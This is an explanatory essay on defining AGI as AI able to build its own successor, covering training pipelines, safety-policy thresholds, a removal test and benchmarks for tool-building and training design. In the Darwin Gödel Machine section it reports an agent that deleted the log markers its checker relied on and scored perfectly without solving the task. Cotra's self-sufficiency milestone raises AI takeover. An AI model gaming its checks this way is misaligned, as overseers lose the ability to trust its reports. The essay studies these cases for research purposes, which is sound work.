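# Defining AGI by whether AI can build its own successor

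## What the definition says and where it came from

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI with broad ability at or above the human level, but no test for it is universally accepted. One candidate is the successor definition, under which AI counts as AGI once it can take over the work of building its successor, a more capable AI system. That work has four parts: finding capability gaps (things its builders want the next system to do that the present one can't do reliably or at all), building tools, testing its own work, and helping to design the next system's training.

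Most definitions of AGI compare AI with people. This one mentions people only as those who currently do AI research and development, which includes all the ideas, code, data, experiments, training and evaluation that go into a better AI system.

The four-part wording has no recognised author, and several people have put the idea in different forms. *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, by the research and consulting firm Forrester, contains two of the four parts. The firm's August 2025 criteria define AGI as software that pursues goals across domains by learning skills, working with people and machines, and building software tools. Forrester expects the earliest stage of AGI to spot gaps in its own knowledge, though not reliably, and does not mention successors. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) describe the whole process without dividing it into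 parts. They define "Recursive AI" as an AI that runs the full cycle of AI research and development with no human input and so produces markedly more advanced systems. This is much stricter than "helping to design" the training.

### How laboratories make a frontier model

The four parts are easier to understand with some background on how companies build AI now. Frontier models, the most capable at a given time, are mostly large language models, which are neural networks with a huge number of adjustable numbers called weights.

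Pretraining is the first and largest stage. A training algorithm runs a vast body of text and other data through the network, adjusting the weights a little at a time to make it better at predicting the next word. Musser explains in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that this task requires considerable knowledge of the world as well as grammar. The resulting model can attempt an open-ended range of tasks. Researchers must choose the network's structure, the mix of data and the use of computing power beforehand. They test the options on small models because a full run costs too much to repeat.

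Post-training covers the later stages, which shape a model's skills and behaviour. Much of it is now reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and the algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Someone has to supply the tasks, and the pseudonymous blogger invertedpassion (2026), in *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement*, gives the example of a cross-border leveraged buyout, a company takeover financed largely by debt. A data company hires a specialist in such deals, who designs a simulated workplace with a data room, spreadsheets and criteria for success. The workplace is for an AI agent, a system that takes many steps towards a goal using software tools. Laboratories buy these environments by the thousand, and invertedpassion puts the industry that makes them at about $10 billion.

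A finished model runs inside a harness, the software that gives it memory, tools and instructions. The harness can matter as much as the training. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 in the standard harness and 99.9% with an adapter that kept its reasoning from one request to the next. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule) in which agents explore unfamiliar environments and work out the goal themselves.

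Staff evaluate models throughout the process. They run benchmarks, read transcripts of failures and compare versions, and they use what they learn when planning the next model.

### Where the four parts fit

Finding capability gaps comes after evaluating one model and before planning the next. Listing failures is easier than working out which ones share a cause and which are worth fixing, and some gaps don't show up as failures. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a case in which a strength hides a weakness. Models have had almost no ability to store new long-term memories, so users load entire codebases into the text that the model can attend to at once. This gets the work done, though inefficiently, and the missing ability goes unnoticed until a task lasts for days or weeks.

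Tool-building is spread more widely, since the harness, the programs that clean training data, the graders that score attempts, and the practice environments are all tools. AI already does some of this work. According to invertedpassion, agents are improving every part of the reinforcement learning process and could speed up jobs such as interviewing human experts about their trade.

An agent can test its work by running a program it has written to see whether the program crashes, or by training two small models, identical except for one change, to see whether the change helps. Only the second kind of test yields knowledge about how to build a better model. A chatbot that criticises its own draft answer and tries again does neither kind of testing in the relevant sense. It spends more computation on one answer, and its weights don't change.

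Designing the training covers both pretraining and post-training, which means choosing the data, the network, the tasks to practise and what to reward. This part ties the definition to successors. An AI that wrote a better harness for itself, on the scale of the Astra adapter, would have made a more capable system without training anything. A lenient judge might call that system a successor, but the fourth part of the definition rules that reading out.

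The definition doesn't cover chips, electricity or money. A company could meet it while people still built its data centres and paid the bills. Hendrycks and colleagues use a separate term, "Self-Sustaining AI", for a system that can acquire its own resources and keep itself running indefinitely.

### Good, seed AI and Karnofsky

The idea is older than the term AGI. In 1965 Irving John Good, a mathematician who had worked alongside Alan Turing, published a short argument which Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, quotes. It goes in four steps:

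1. Suppose an "ultraintelligent" machine, one far better than any person at every intellectual activity.
2. "[T]he design of machines is one of these intellectual activities."
3. The machine could therefore design better machines.
4. An "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

Good's machine has to outperform "any man, however clever", which means any individual. Large organisations build today's models, and a system could outperform each of their researchers individually without being able to replace them all together. The fourth step also depends on how quickly improvements become harder to find. If each is much harder to find than the last, better designers may produce only slightly better machines.

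Good assumes a machine that is superior at everything and deduces that it can build machines, whereas proponents of the successor definition start from the ability to build and leave open what else the system can do. Both arguments rely on the idea that AI can in principle design AI, because that design is intellectual work.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, turned the idea into a plan for building AI. In this plan, people write a "seed AI", a program that can understand and rewrite its own design, and each rewritten version does the next rewrite. The general name for this is recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly improves AI and each improved system does more to produce the next. Salvaggio credits Yudkowsky with popularising the term. *Recursive Self-Improvement* (Heusser, 2026), a sceptical post on a software consultancy's blog, suggests that the term may have first appeared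 in Yudkowsky's paper "Levels of Organization in General Intelligence", from around 2002.

That paper was a contribution to a book with the working title *Real AI*, and the term AGI came from the same project. The contributors rejected *Real AI*, and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, proposed "artificial general intelligence", according to *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), an article on the Chinese business and technology site 虎嗅网. Yudkowsky took part in the discussion. The physicist Mark Gubrud had used the phrase in 1997, in an article on military automation and the risks of technology, but hardly anyone had noticed. The terms "AGI" and "seed AI" therefore developed during the same period with different meanings. AGI was the kind of machine the group hoped to build, and a seed AI was a way of getting there that could begin well below human ability at most things.

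Another difference is that a seed AI rewrites itself, while a frontier model in 2026 helps people train a separate model with new weights. Salvaggio asks what exactly the "self" in recursive self-improvement is, and Heusser complains that AI companies have subtly changed the definition. Speaking of a successor avoids the puzzle, since the new system has to be better than the old one but need not be the same system in any sense.

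The third source is Holden Karnofsky, a founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. In 2016 Karnofsky defined "transformative AI" by its effects, as AI that brings about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. In 2021 Karnofsky introduced the idea of a "Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement". In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) count this among the first statements of automated research as the threshold that matters. Karnofsky's process covers all of science and technology, including AI research, so it would presumably meet the successor definition along the way. But a system could meet the successor definition by being excellent at training models and still be of no use to a chemist. Neither Karnofsky's idea nor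 the successor definition requires a single machine with a mind like a person's.

### Whether this is AGI at all

Sarma and colleagues treat AGI as "a family of related concepts" and describe eight of them, including recursive self-improvement. Language models drafted most of the review's text, and the human authors directed and checked it.

| Concept | AI qualifies when it |
|---|---|
| Economic task completion | does most economically valuable work at or above human level |
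| High-level machine intelligence | carries out most professions as well as a typical person |
| Top-human-expert-dominating AI | equals or beats the best professionals at virtually every cognitive task |
| Cognitive equivalence | matches a well-educated adult across the core mental abilities |
| Autonomous goal-pursuit | forms and pursues complex goals without people specifying the methods |
| Recursive self-improvement | automates all or nearly all of AI research and development |
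| Scientific research automation | does original research at expert level, from hypothesis to experiment |
| Transformative AI | causes very large economic or social change |

Two kinds of definition in this family are the main alternatives to the successor definition. Under a task-based definition, AI is general when it matches people across a stated range of tasks or mental abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues propose one that tests ten groups of abilities against the standard of a well-educated adult.

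An economic definition calls AI general when it can do, or does, most paid work, or when it has an economic effect of a stated size. The best-known wording is in OpenAI's charter. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd describes a demanding version, under which people would rather hire an AI than a human for almost any job. Todd judged that AI had clearly not met this standard by the time of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

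Sarma and colleagues use the economic wording in their own definition of "AGI". They also have some evidence that the choice of definition matters. In wargames held in 2024, participants recommended very different policies depending on how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had.

Hendrycks and colleagues treat the ability to build a successor as separate from AGI. They list Recursive AI as its own kind of AI, and say that such kinds can arrive before or after AGI. Their definition of AGI uses well-educated adults as the standard. Most of these adults could not run a training programme for a frontier model, so an AI that matched them on every test might still be unable to build its successor. An AI that was excellent at building successors could also fail the tests of hearing or reaction time without its work suffering.

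Other sources separate AGI from recursive self-improvement. *What comes after AGI?* (Genewein, 2026), an essay by a research scientist at Google DeepMind, lists recursive self-improvement as one of four pathways from AGI to superintelligence, along with larger models, new technical paradigms and better coordination between agents. Building successors is therefore something that may follow AGI. A second article from the Chinese site 虎嗅网, *递归自我改进（RSI）成为AI新热词* (2026), treats AGI as a question of whether AI can do general cognitive work comparable to a person's, and recursive self-improvement as a question of whether AI can change the system that generates those abilities.

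The sharpest disagreement comes from the view that AGI would have little need of successors. *What do I mean by artificial general intelligence*, a LessWrong forum post, notes that today's AI gets better at a task only when someone does more research and development, using more data, new training environments or changed algorithms to produce a new model. AGI, as the post defines it, is a single design that needs no further development once it is built. Copies of it learn everything in the economy for themselves, as people did with brains that have barely changed since our ancestors lived on the savannah. By that standard, automating AI research keeps the same cumbersome procedure and changes only who carries it out.

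I think a defender has a fair reply available.

If AI does all of the research, the AI and its computers, taken together, do learn new tasks without human help. The two views then differ only on how slow and expensive that learning is.

### The case for the definition

Todd points out that definitions exist to pick out important concepts. The main argument for the successor definition is that it picks out a job with large consequences, while rival definitions mostly describe a resemblance to people. Ben Goertzel, one of the first researchers to use the term AGI for their work, told Musser that "[t]he human level is an arbitrary point". Nothing in particular has to happen when a machine matches an educated adult at recalling stories, but if AI takes over AI research, the pace at which AI gains every other ability may change.

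People who plan for AI risk already watch for this. Sarma and colleagues note that Anthropic's safety policy treats autonomous AI research and development as a threshold that calls for stronger precautions. They call the acceleration of AI research by AI the leading indicator most relevant to rapid gains in capability, and say that forecasters who expect a long wait should revise their assumptions if AI substantially automates more than half of AI research.

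A second reason is that today's AI systems have uneven abilities. They outperform experts at some tasks and fail at others that people find easy. The AI policy researcher Helen Toner observes that the differences between definitions once seemed as though they might not matter in practice, because AI might have progressed smoothly from the level of a mouse to that of a chimpanzee and then a human. When progress is uneven, a score averaged over many abilities can hide how well a system does at the one that matters. Under a definition based on one job, weaknesses count only if they affect that job.

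People can also check whether an AI meets this definition. The AGI Society pointed out that neither OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, nor Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave a definition or a test when they spoke of AGI as having arrived in September 2026.

How general an AI must be to build its successor depends on how much human help it may take. An AI that could only train models would be a specialist, however important, so the job may seem too narrow to deserve the word "general". But post-training draws on knowledge of many fields. To build a practice environment for cross-border buyouts, someone must know what a good buyout looks like, and the same goes for medicine, law and everything else the next model should be able to do. A system that could find a model's weaknesses and write tests for them across all those fields would need broad knowledge. It could get some of that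 knowledge by interviewing human experts, but then people would still be supplying part of what the successor needs.

The wording of the definition leaves the same uncertainty. In February 2026 OpenAI described GPT-5.3-Codex as "our first model that was instrumental in creating itself". If helping to build the next system were enough, that model could arguably count as AGI. Sarma and colleagues set a far higher threshold, comprehensive automation of the work, and regard help with code, experiment design and training data as a limited contribution.

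## Deciding how much of the work AI must take over

An AI can help design its successor while doing very little of the work. Suppose a laboratory has 300 researchers, and an AI agent suggests one change to the mix of training data, which the researchers test and keep. The next model would have been nearly as good without the agent's help. To take over the work, AI would have to do enough that a better model would still be built if the researchers left.

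The successor definition requires AI to take over the work as a whole, but only to help with the design of training. Read literally, this puts the threshold between helping and taking over completely. AI finds the gaps, builds the tools and runs the tests, while people still make the final decisions about how to train the next model.

Companies that write safety policies have had to be more exact, because those policies oblige them to act when an AI crosses a threshold. In 2025 Anthropic split its threshold for AI research into a lower level, the ability to automate all entry-level AI research work, and a higher one, the ability to dramatically speed up the growth of AI capabilities. Junior researchers mostly run experiments that someone more senior has chosen, so an AI could replace all of them while people still made the important choices.

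Before looking at any evidence, a judge has to decide which jobs count, how much direction people may give, what counts as a successor, and whether AI must also supply its own chips and power.

### Which jobs count

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario "AI 2027", defines its levels by the staff that AI could replace. Todd lists them:

- An **Automated Coder** can do all the coding at a company that is trying to build AGI, replacing its entire software engineering staff.
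- A **Superhuman AI Researcher** can fully automate AI research and development.
- A **Superintelligent AI Researcher** is further above the company's best human researcher than that person is above the median one, by a factor of two.

An Automated Coder would handle most of the tool-building and could run any test described to it. It falls short of the successor definition because it might still be poor at deciding which weakness to work on or noticing that a line of research has failed. A Superhuman AI Researcher goes beyond the definition, since full automation leaves nothing for people to do. A Superintelligent AI Researcher is a higher level still. If the median researcher scored 100 on a scale of research skill and the best scored 130, it would need 190. Building a successor doesn't require that much skill. Many copies of a competent researcher might be able to do it, if they were cheap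 enough.

The safety policies also define their thresholds partly by the jobs AI could take over. Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on July 8, a model crosses the threshold if Anthropic finds that its models could fully substitute for all of its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. A model can also cross it under a separate test based on the speed of progress. According to The Rundown AI's *Chinese researchers outline AI that can build its successors* (2026), Google DeepMind sets its equivalent threshold at full automation of a Google team that works on improving AI capabilities, at roughly comparable total cost. The same article says OpenAI places fully automated AI research and development at its Critical level, where its policy is to halt further development until it has specified adequate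 safeguards and security controls.

The limits on cost matter because if an AI could do a researcher's job but cost a hundred times the salary, the company would keep the researcher and little would change.

Anthropic's wording also leaves some people out. A specialist who designs a practice environment for cross-border buyouts is neither a research scientist nor a research engineer at the laboratory, and usually works for a supplier. AI could replace Anthropic's whole research staff while thousands of outside experts went on supplying the tasks and grading criteria. Their work affects what the next model learns, so there is a better case for counting it than for counting the work of people who negotiate electricity contracts. But counting it would make the definition considerably harder to meet, since AI would then need expert knowledge of every field in which the successor is supposed to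 improve.

A definition can require that AI has replaced these people, or only that it could. Anthropic asks what its models "would be able to" do, and the successor definition says that AI *can* take over, so a laboratory could cross the threshold without dismissing anyone. Dismissals depend partly on the laboratory's staffing decisions, as well as on what AI can do.

### How much direction people may give

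In September 2026, 35 Chinese researchers, some of them from ByteDance, Tsinghua and Shanghai AI Lab, published *The Last AI Built by Humans*, a roadmap for AI that builds its own successors. They hope that such AI could contain the rising cost of developing new models, according to Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* (2026). The paper sorts systems into five levels by the decisions that people have handed over. In The Rundown AI's account they run as follows:

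1. AI carries out upgrades that people designed.
2. AI diagnoses its own weak spots and decides how to fix them.
3. AI decides what the model learns next.
4. AI decides how the model adapts after deployment.
5. AI can redesign the improvement process itself.

*Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) summarises the same ladder as control over execution, strategy, experience, adaptation in deployment, and the mechanisms of improvement that later systems inherit. Finding capability gaps belongs to Level 2 and choosing what to train on belongs to Level 3, so the successor definition is at about Level 3. The definition doesn't require AI to invent a new way of improving AI.

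However, a high level does not guarantee good work. The researchers placed 491 existing papers on their ladder and put 5.9% of them, about 29, at Level 5, though nobody thinks 29 systems can replace a laboratory's staff. A small program that rewrites its own improvement procedure can sit at the top of the ladder even if it gains almost nothing, while an agent that does nine-tenths of a laboratory's experimental work as instructed sits at the bottom. The paper allows for this by separating "structural" from "effective" recursion, which appears to distinguish having a self-improvement loop from benefiting from it. Achieving sustained gains from one generation of models to the next remains an open problem.

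At OpenAI, AI seems to do a great deal of the work, but at a low level. *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI* (Scribner, 2026) relays an OpenAI employee's account that the company has largely automated the training of new experimental models, with AI systems running the experiments under human direction.

Views differ on how much human direction could remain. Yang, a source in a Der Spiegel article (2026), takes the strictest view, that a truly self-learning system would need only one instruction, to develop a superintelligence, and would break that goal into smaller tasks itself. Yang objects to calling current systems self-improving because people still decide which part of the code the AI should work on. The Chinese researchers are more permissive and, even at Level 5, let people set objectives, protect the evaluations, grant access to resources and veto releases.

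Their position is more sensible. The head of a research institute also sets goals, approves budgets and stops projects, but that doesn't mean the head does the research. What matters is who works out, given a broad aim, that the model is weak at planning, that the cause is probably in the training data, and that a particular experiment would show it. If people make those decisions, AI is assisting them, however many hours it works.

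Chojecki (2025), in *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*, offers a way to put numbers on this. Each change to a system goes through three stages, and each stage gets a score between 0 and 1 for how far AI did it alone:

- **Propose** scores 1 if the AI came up with the change and 0 if a person specified it.
- **Implement** is the share of the edits that the AI made automatically.
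- **Validate** is the share of the acceptance checks that ran without human judgement.

The overall score is a weighted average of the three scores. Two invented cases, both with equal weights, show how it can mislead. In the first, a person specifies the change, the AI makes all the edits, and 90% of the checks are automatic, which gives (0 + 1 + 0.9) / 3, or about 0.63. In the second, the AI thinks of the change and makes 80% of the edits, but people carry out 90% of the checks, which gives (1 + 0.8 + 0.1) / 3, also about 0.63. A judge should keep the three scores separate, because the average doesn't show whether the AI thought of the change or how much of the checking people still do.

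### The removal test

Todd suggests a different approach, which avoids listing jobs or decisions. AI has automated AI research if progress would slow down more when a laboratory stopped using the AI than when it fired all the human researchers. Here are two invented laboratories, with progress in arbitrary units per year:

| | Laboratory A | Laboratory B |
|---|---|---|
| Progress with people and AI | 100 | 100 |
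| Progress without AI | 30 | 30 |
| Progress without human researchers | 20 | 40 |
| Loss from removing the AI | 70 | 70 |
| Loss from removing the researchers | 80 | 60 |
| Result | AI fails | AI passes |

In Laboratory A, losing the researchers would reduce output more than losing the AI would, so the AI fails the test. In Laboratory B, the AI passes, even though the laboratory would lose 60% of its output without people. In both laboratories, the two losses add up to more than 100%, because people and AI make each other more productive.

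The AI passes the test if *P* − *H* is greater than *P* − *A*, where *P* is progress with both people and AI, *H* is progress by people alone, and *A* is progress by AI alone. This simplifies to *A* > *H*, so the test compares AI working alone with people working alone, regardless of how much they achieve together. An AI that could make 3 units of progress alone would pass if people alone could make only 2, even if together they made 100.

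The comparison excludes ordinary tools. Modern researchers would work far more slowly without compilers, the programs that turn source code into something a computer can run. But a compiler makes no progress on its own, so it doesn't qualify.

The test could mislead a judge over time, because an AI that hasn't improved can start to pass if people become less able to make progress without it. Suppose that people alone could once have made 45 units of progress and AI alone could make 40. The researchers then let agents write all their code for two years and get out of practice, and the laboratory stops hiring engineers. People alone could now make only 30 units, so the AI passes even though it can still make only 40.

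The result also depends on details that Todd's one-sentence version doesn't specify. A laboratory that gives up only its newest model and goes back to the previous one loses much less than one that gives up all its AI. And for a week or two after the researchers left, the agents could work through experiments that people had already planned, which would make them look more capable than they are. A fair version would remove all the AI, allow enough time to build a whole new model, and measure how much progress continues without people. A judge who took "take over" to mean nearly all of the work could require 80 or 90 units out of 100, and Laboratory B would then fail.

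### What counts as a successor

Researchers use "self-improvement" for very different things. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) lists systems that revise an answer before giving it, models that train on data they generated, agents that rewrite their own code, and systems that carry out AI research. It argues that the shared vocabulary hides large differences in ambition and risk. Some definitions cover most of this list. *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (2026) defines recursive self-improvement as a process in which an AI system "participates in modifying itself", keeps the changes and continues to use the revised version. This definition seems to include an agent that adds a reminder to its own instructions and reads it the next day.

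The successor definition requires newly trained weights, because designing the training is one of its four parts. It leaves open what the new model must be better at. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026), which concerns AI that acts in the physical world, separates several kinds of improvement that are easy to run together:

- **Better behaviour.** The new system scores higher than the old one on the same tasks.
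- **A better training procedure.** Take two copies of one starting system, train one with the old procedure and the other with the new, give both the same resources, and compare the results. The new procedure is better if its copy scores higher.
- **A better improver.** The system that does the improving revises itself, and the revised version beats the one that made it.

A model could build a successor that was much better at medicine but no better at AI research. This would satisfy the successor definition as it stands, because being better at medicine counts as better behaviour. It would not count as recursive self-improvement as *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) describes it, where an AI creates a better AI, "which in turn designs and creates an even better one". The successor definition requires only the first step in that chain. The chain is what would cause AI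 progress to accelerate, so anyone who adopts the definition because of that acceleration should also require the successor to be better at building AI.

Another question is how large the improvement must be and how quickly it must come. The alternative way to cross Anthropic's threshold is a "dramatic acceleration". Anthropic must observe or expect progress in overall AI capabilities at twice the rate it would otherwise expect, and also at twice the fastest rate it has seen over at least three generations of models without significant help from AI. It must be plausible that automated research, rather than more staff or computing power, accounts for much of the doubling. The trend must also look likely to lead to still greater acceleration.

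Doubling the rate of progress means making two years of progress in one. Anthropic gives the example of a normal year in which computing power triples and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a combined ninefold gain. At double the rate, the gain in a year would be 81-fold (9 × 9). Doubling every researcher's productivity would not necessarily achieve that, because doubling the input to research does not always double progress.

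OpenAI uses a higher figure and measures against a fixed year. The Rundown AI reports that one indicator of OpenAI's Critical level is sustained improvement across model generations in one-fifth of the time equivalent work took in 2024. A generation that took ten months in 2024 would have to take two. A laboratory working three times as fast as in 2024 because of AI would probably be over Anthropic's line but well short of OpenAI's indicator.

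Measures of speed don't require anyone to decide who did what, but things other than AI doing more of the work can produce the same speed. A laboratory that bought many chips might move twice as fast with no change in its AI's share of the work. Anthropic's clause about plausible causes addresses this, but applying it requires the judgement that a simple measure was supposed to avoid, and the company acknowledges that its threshold has been hard to apply.

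Chojecki measures single changes more cleanly, by comparing a revised system with a frozen copy of the old one on the same unseen tasks. If the revised system rises from 50 to 60 while the frozen copy drifts from 50 to 53 because the testing conditions changed, the revision gets credit for 7 points, not 10. No laboratory could easily do this for a whole generation of models, since it would have to build each one twice, once with AI and once without.

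### What the "self" is

Salvaggio's question about the "self" in recursive self-improvement has at least three possible answers: a single model, the model with its harness, or the whole laboratory, with its models, computers and staff.

Salvaggio thinks the choice matters because where we draw the boundary of a system affects what we can expect it to do. The agents in a laboratory mostly come from the same training. If they choose the tasks, attempt them, grade the attempts and train on the results, they are likely to converge on the same few things. Salvaggio compares this to a microphone picking up its own loudspeaker until people hear only noise. To keep improving, the system needs varied input, something that generates a signal of what counts as better, and something that can change the signal when it stops being useful. Salvaggio thinks a model currently can't generate signals of equal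 quality at every layer of its own architecture. Each automated signal replaces human judgement for one kind of task, and the quality of the improvement is limited by how well the signal replaces that judgement.

The usual reply is that no single AI has to improve itself. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, argue that the feedback process, in which better AI leads to better AI research, matters rather than whether one AI rewrites its own code. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models this process mathematically for a whole research and development system instead of an isolated agent. In the model, three quantities govern the feedback: how much of a gain in AI capability turns into more productive research, how long that takes, and how quickly further improvements become harder to find. Some of the potential gain may be lost during development.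 None of these quantities depends on whether the new model is "the same" AI as the old one.

That reply deals with identity, but not with Salvaggio's point about signals. If the AI's proposals are good only because people keep telling it which results matter, the feedback is real and the people are part of it. The reply also makes the definition too broad. If the "self" is a whole laboratory of people and computers, the industry crossed the threshold decades ago, because such a laboratory has always been able to produce a better AI than its last one.

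The successor definition should therefore apply to all the AI that a laboratory uses, including the harnesses, tools and computers it runs on, but not the researchers. A single model would be too narrow a unit, since one model may write the code while a second grades it and a third cleans the data. With this boundary, a judge also knows what to switch off in the removal test.

### Chips, power and Cotra's wider milestone

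Leaving chips and power to people seems right for a definition about AI research, as long as a judge compares the successor with the model that human researchers could have built on the same hardware. A successor may be better than its predecessor only because it had ten times as many chips. Todd treats AI that automates its own factors of production, such as chips and solar panels, as a separate milestone from AI that automates AI research.

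In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who edits the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, proposed a milestone called a "completely self-sufficient AI population", which covers the whole supply chain. It consists of AI systems, the chips they run on, the industry that makes and powers those chips, and the robots that build and maintain that industry. The population is self-sufficient if the AIs could keep making copies of themselves indefinitely after every human suddenly died.

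This would require an enormous amount of physical work. Robots would have to repair the power grid and the buildings, mine high-purity quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips with lithography machines, and build new data centres and power sources. Over longer periods, the AIs would run short of materials and have to find substitutes, which would require new science.

Cotra's milestone also depends on what people have built. AIs might be capable of running a power station, but if people were still running the power stations when humanity died out, there might be no robots in place to take over. Cotra regards this as an advantage for forecasting, and expects regulation, habit or physical bottlenecks to delay automation by no more than a couple of years once AI can do every part of the work. Even so, there may be a period when people still do odd jobs and nobody can be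 sure how replaceable they are.

The milestone doesn't require AI to improve, so a population of AIs that made perfect copies of itself would meet it without building a successor. Cotra left improvement out to keep the threshold minimal, but expected that such a population could quickly train far more capable systems.

Cotra thought that a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and more likely than not within ten, by early 2036. Todd put the chance of automated AI research before 2029 at about 25%. Subtracting one estimate from the other would not give a reliable gap, since different people were estimating different things. But a laboratory could meet the successor definition several years before anyone could meet Cotra's, because nearly everything her definition adds is physical, and mines and chip factories take years to build. The gap would be shorter if automated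 research soon produced good robots.

The extra requirement matters most to people who worry about AI taking over the world, which is Cotra's professional interest. AIs that killed everyone before becoming self-sufficient would soon lose their power supply. Whether AIs can keep their power running has little to do with whether they can design a training run.

### A checklist for judging a claim

Someone who has to decide whether a particular laboratory's AI meets the definition could ask:

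1. **Jobs.** Could AI do the work of everyone who affects what the next model learns, including outside experts, at a cost the laboratory would pay?
2. **Direction.** Given only a broad aim, a budget and the possibility of a veto, does AI find the gaps and choose the experiments?
3. **Removal.** Over the time it takes to build a new model, would the laboratory lose more without all its AI than without its researchers? How much progress would survive without the researchers?
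4. **Successor.** Is the result a newly trained model that is better than the AI that built it, including at AI research?
5. **Hardware.** Is it at least as good as what people could have built with the same chips?

Some answers make the threshold trivial to meet. If any contribution counts as taking part, GPT-5.3-Codex met it in February 2026, by OpenAI's own description. If an edited harness counts as a successor, many agents meet it every day. Counting the human researchers as part of the "self" also makes the threshold trivial.

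Cotra's supply chain sets a threshold that is almost impossible to reach, and so does Yang's single instruction if it means that nobody may step in afterwards. On that reading, an AI could qualify only if its company gave up the right to stop a release. No careful company would do that, however good the AI was, so the threshold would measure the company's caution more than the AI's ability.

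## Testing the four abilities one by one

The most direct test of the successor definition would be to give AI a laboratory's computers and a broad aim, then see whether it produces a better model. This is too expensive to do often, so researchers test parts of the work over hours or days. These tests can produce a false pass, in which a system scores well without having the ability being tested. Tool-building is the easiest ability to check, because people can run a tool and see whether it works.

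### Building tools

A judge should look for an AI that notices where a tool would help, builds it, and then does better on new tasks with the tool than without it. The underlying model has to stay the same, or the gain might come from a better model.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues held the model fixed in the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system they published in 2025. The name comes from the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. Nobody could supply such proofs for a working coding agent, so Zhang and colleagues replaced the proof with a test:

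1. They built a basic coding agent from a language model and a simple harness that could run commands and edit files.
2. The system picked an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants.
3. That agent's failed tasks served as the basis for a proposed improvement, and the agent made the change to its own code.
4. The new version attempted a set of coding tasks. If it could still edit code, it joined the archive with its score.
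5. The system repeated this for 80 rounds.

The tasks came from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bug reports from open-source software, where a fix counts if the software passes its tests. The score rose from 20% to 50%. The language model's weights never changed, so the whole gain came from the harness. For instance, the agents gave themselves better ways to view and edit files, and began writing several solutions and picking one.

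This is good evidence of tool-building, though people wrote the loop, chose the benchmark and set the rule for picking parents. No one trained a new model, so it isn't evidence that AI can build its own successor.

Picking the best of many versions can produce a false pass by luck. Suppose 80 versions of an agent each have a true success rate of 40%, and each attempts 60 tasks. Their scores will scatter by about 6 percentage points around 40%, and the best of the 80 will typically score around 55%. A rise of 30 points is too large for this to explain, but a judge should still check how the winning version does on tasks that weren't used to choose it.

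Cheating is the other risk. Zhang and colleagues also asked the system to stop agents from pretending to have used tools, for example by claiming to have run tests when they hadn't. The checking program relied on markers that real tool use left in the logs. One version removed the markers and got a perfect score without solving the problem.

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, worked on tools closer to the training of frontier models. A person supplies a starting program and a second program that scores it. Google's Gemini models propose edits, the scoring program tests them, and the models draw on the best versions to propose further edits. AlphaEvolve found a better rule for assigning jobs to machines, which recovered an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources. It also made one of the calculations used to train Gemini 23% faster, which shortened the training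 by 1%.

A large speedup in one part of training can save little time overall. AlphaEvolve made one calculation 23% faster, but this cut total training time by only 1%. A calculation that runs 1.23 times as fast takes about 19% less time, so this one must have taken up only about 5% of the training time to begin with. AlphaEvolve did improve the training of the models it ran on, but the effect on each generation was small.

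The jobs have since become much larger. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) lists several recent AI achievements, including the translation of Bun, a 500,000-line software project, from one programming language to another in under two weeks. The job was demanding, but its goal was unusually clear because the new program should do what the old one did.

AI agents have more difficulty with laboratories' own software. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, but fail 75% of complex coding tasks on inference software, which runs finished models.

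Evaluators can also easily credit AI with work that people steered. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), two researchers at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, gave participants eight hours of active working time to speed up a script that fine-tunes a model. They randomly assigned each participant one of two Claude models. People with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as people with Opus 4.6 got in eight, which makes them about 1.8 times as fast. The experiment compares the two models as assistants, so measuring tool-building by AI would require another group in which the AI worked alone.

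### Designing training

Here the judge gives an AI a starting model, a goal and limited computing power, and compares the result with what experts could achieve with the same resources.

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) is a test of this kind for post-training. An agent receives a base model (one that has only been pretrained), a benchmark to improve it on, internet access and ten hours on one H100, a widely used AI chip. It gets no starter code, training data or suggested settings. There are four small base models and seven benchmarks, so a full evaluation takes 28 runs. Agents may not train on the test questions or submit a different model. A language model checks for cheating, and a run that breaks these rules gets the base model's original score.

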